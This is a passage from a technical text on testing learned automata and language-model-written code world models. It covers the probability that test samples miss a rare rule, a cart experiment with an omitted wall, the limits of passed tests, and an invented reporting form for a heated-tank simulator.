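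The equivalent for a learned automaton is a directed search for inputs on which the automaton and the network differ. The search's success rate is a poor measure of how often errors occur in normal use, so an engineer should report the search result separately from a sampled error rate.

### When the sample misses a rule

A directed search needs some sign of where to look. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models that provide no such sign because they are exactly right except for one missing rule. A code world model is a program that a language model writes to simulate an environment. If the program reproduces a sample of recorded transitions, it passes the test, and a planner then uses it to choose actions.

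If a random run triggers the rule with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

If the program also has to pass a separate test with M fresh runs, the chance that both samples miss the rule is (1 − r)^(N+M). If the program omits the rule whenever the training runs contain no example of it, this is the chance that it omits the rule for that reason and still passes the test.

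One experiment used a simulated cart with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. With the wall at position 8, about 1.03% of random runs reached it. The formula predicts that a test with 40 runs will accept a program without the wall 66.2% of the time, and 300 such tests accepted it 66.7% of the time. With 80 runs, the predicted rate falls to about 44%. It takes about 290 runs to have a 95% chance of reaching the wall at least once.

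The planner reached the wall far more often than the random runs did. With a model that lacked the wall, it drove the cart into the wall in all 20 episodes and stayed there, trying to reach the large reward. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the correct model. How often an error occurs in the test data can therefore be a poor guide to how often it occurs in use, for the same reason that an agent's traces give a biased picture of its environment.

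Aguilar Martín then asked language models to write the programs from descriptions that left out the wall. In 20 of 40 independent samples, no run had reached the wall, and all 20 programs omitted it and passed the test. When samples contained the missing rule, GPT-5.x models wrote it correctly in 105 of 111 attempts for the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop.

In a third environment, the rule applied inside a two-dimensional region, and none of 156 programs recovered it, even though their samples contained examples. Four programs for the pendulum instead included a second stop that did not exist, and no run in their samples had gone far enough to contradict it.

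A stricter tolerance does not help the test detect a missing rule. The program's predictions are exact except at the wall, where the error is much larger than any sensible tolerance. Aguilar Martín varied the tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the test detected the omission equally often.

Smooth models cannot hide an error in this way. Suppose neither of two models changes its output by more than L for each unit of change in the input. If they differ by η at some point, they must differ by more than ε at every input within a distance of

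(η − ε) / (2L).

With an error of 4.2, a tolerance of 0.01 and L = 5.77, this distance is about 0.36. Random tests have a chance of hitting a region of that size. A learned automaton's errors need not fill such a region, because it can lack a single transition and still be exact on every word that doesn't use it. Even for smooth models, the guarantee that Aguilar Martín derived from the cart's test covered a region containing only 1.9% of the planner's queries.

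An engineer also cannot use the formula to find out how rare an unknown rule is. It only gives the probability that a sample misses a rule of an assumed frequency. For example, if a rule affects one run in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of missing it.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even a large test with no disagreements leaves these cases unverified:

- Longer runs. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Tests on shorter games could not have revealed this.
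- Inputs outside the alphabet. If the mapper offers only +10 and −10 degrees, the tests contain no evidence about +5.
- Rare branches. With 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of missing a branch that one run in 10,000 takes.
- Other policies. If a new policy makes no run more than 100 times as likely as before, the bound of 0.0003 rises to at most 0.03. But over 100 steps, a policy that makes each action up to 1.1 times as likely can make a run almost 14,000 times as likely, and the bound becomes useless.
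- A retrained network. Two of the taxi models had the same architecture and almost perfect next-turn scores, but with frequent detours one completed no valid routes and the other completed 74%. The engineer can replay old tests on new weights, but has to measure the error rate again.

### A form for reporting a learned automaton

The following form states the result and its limits together. In this invented example, an engineer has learned an automaton from a neural simulator of a heated tank and wants to know whether the alarm can sound on the step right after a cooling step.

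| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Recurrent simulator, weights version 12, deterministic outputs, hidden vector restored at every reset |
| Alphabet and time step | Inputs +10 and −10 degrees, one per minute; output "alarm" if the signal is above 0.5, otherwise "ok" |
| Automaton | Mealy machine with three states, learned with L#; the engineer stopped there to keep it small |
| Property | No alarm on the step right after cooling; holds for the automaton on words of any length |
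| Conformance suite | 16 tests, complete for up to two extra states; all passed |
| Controller's own runs | 10,000 fresh runs of 200 steps, no disagreement; error rate at most 0.03% per run, with 95% confidence |
| Uniformly random words | 10,000 fresh words of 200 symbols, 12 with a disagreement; error rate at most 0.19% per word, with 95% confidence |
| Errors per step | 30 of 2 million outputs in the random words |
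| Direction of errors | All 30 were alarms that only the automaton gave; no missed alarms, so at most 0.03% of random words contain one, with 95% confidence |
| Directed search | 50,000 runs that looked for an alarm after cooling; none found |
| Not verified | Runs longer than 200 steps, other temperature changes, other controllers, branches too rare for these tests, and the real tank |
| Repeat the tests after | Any change to the weights, mapper, controller, numerical precision or hardware |
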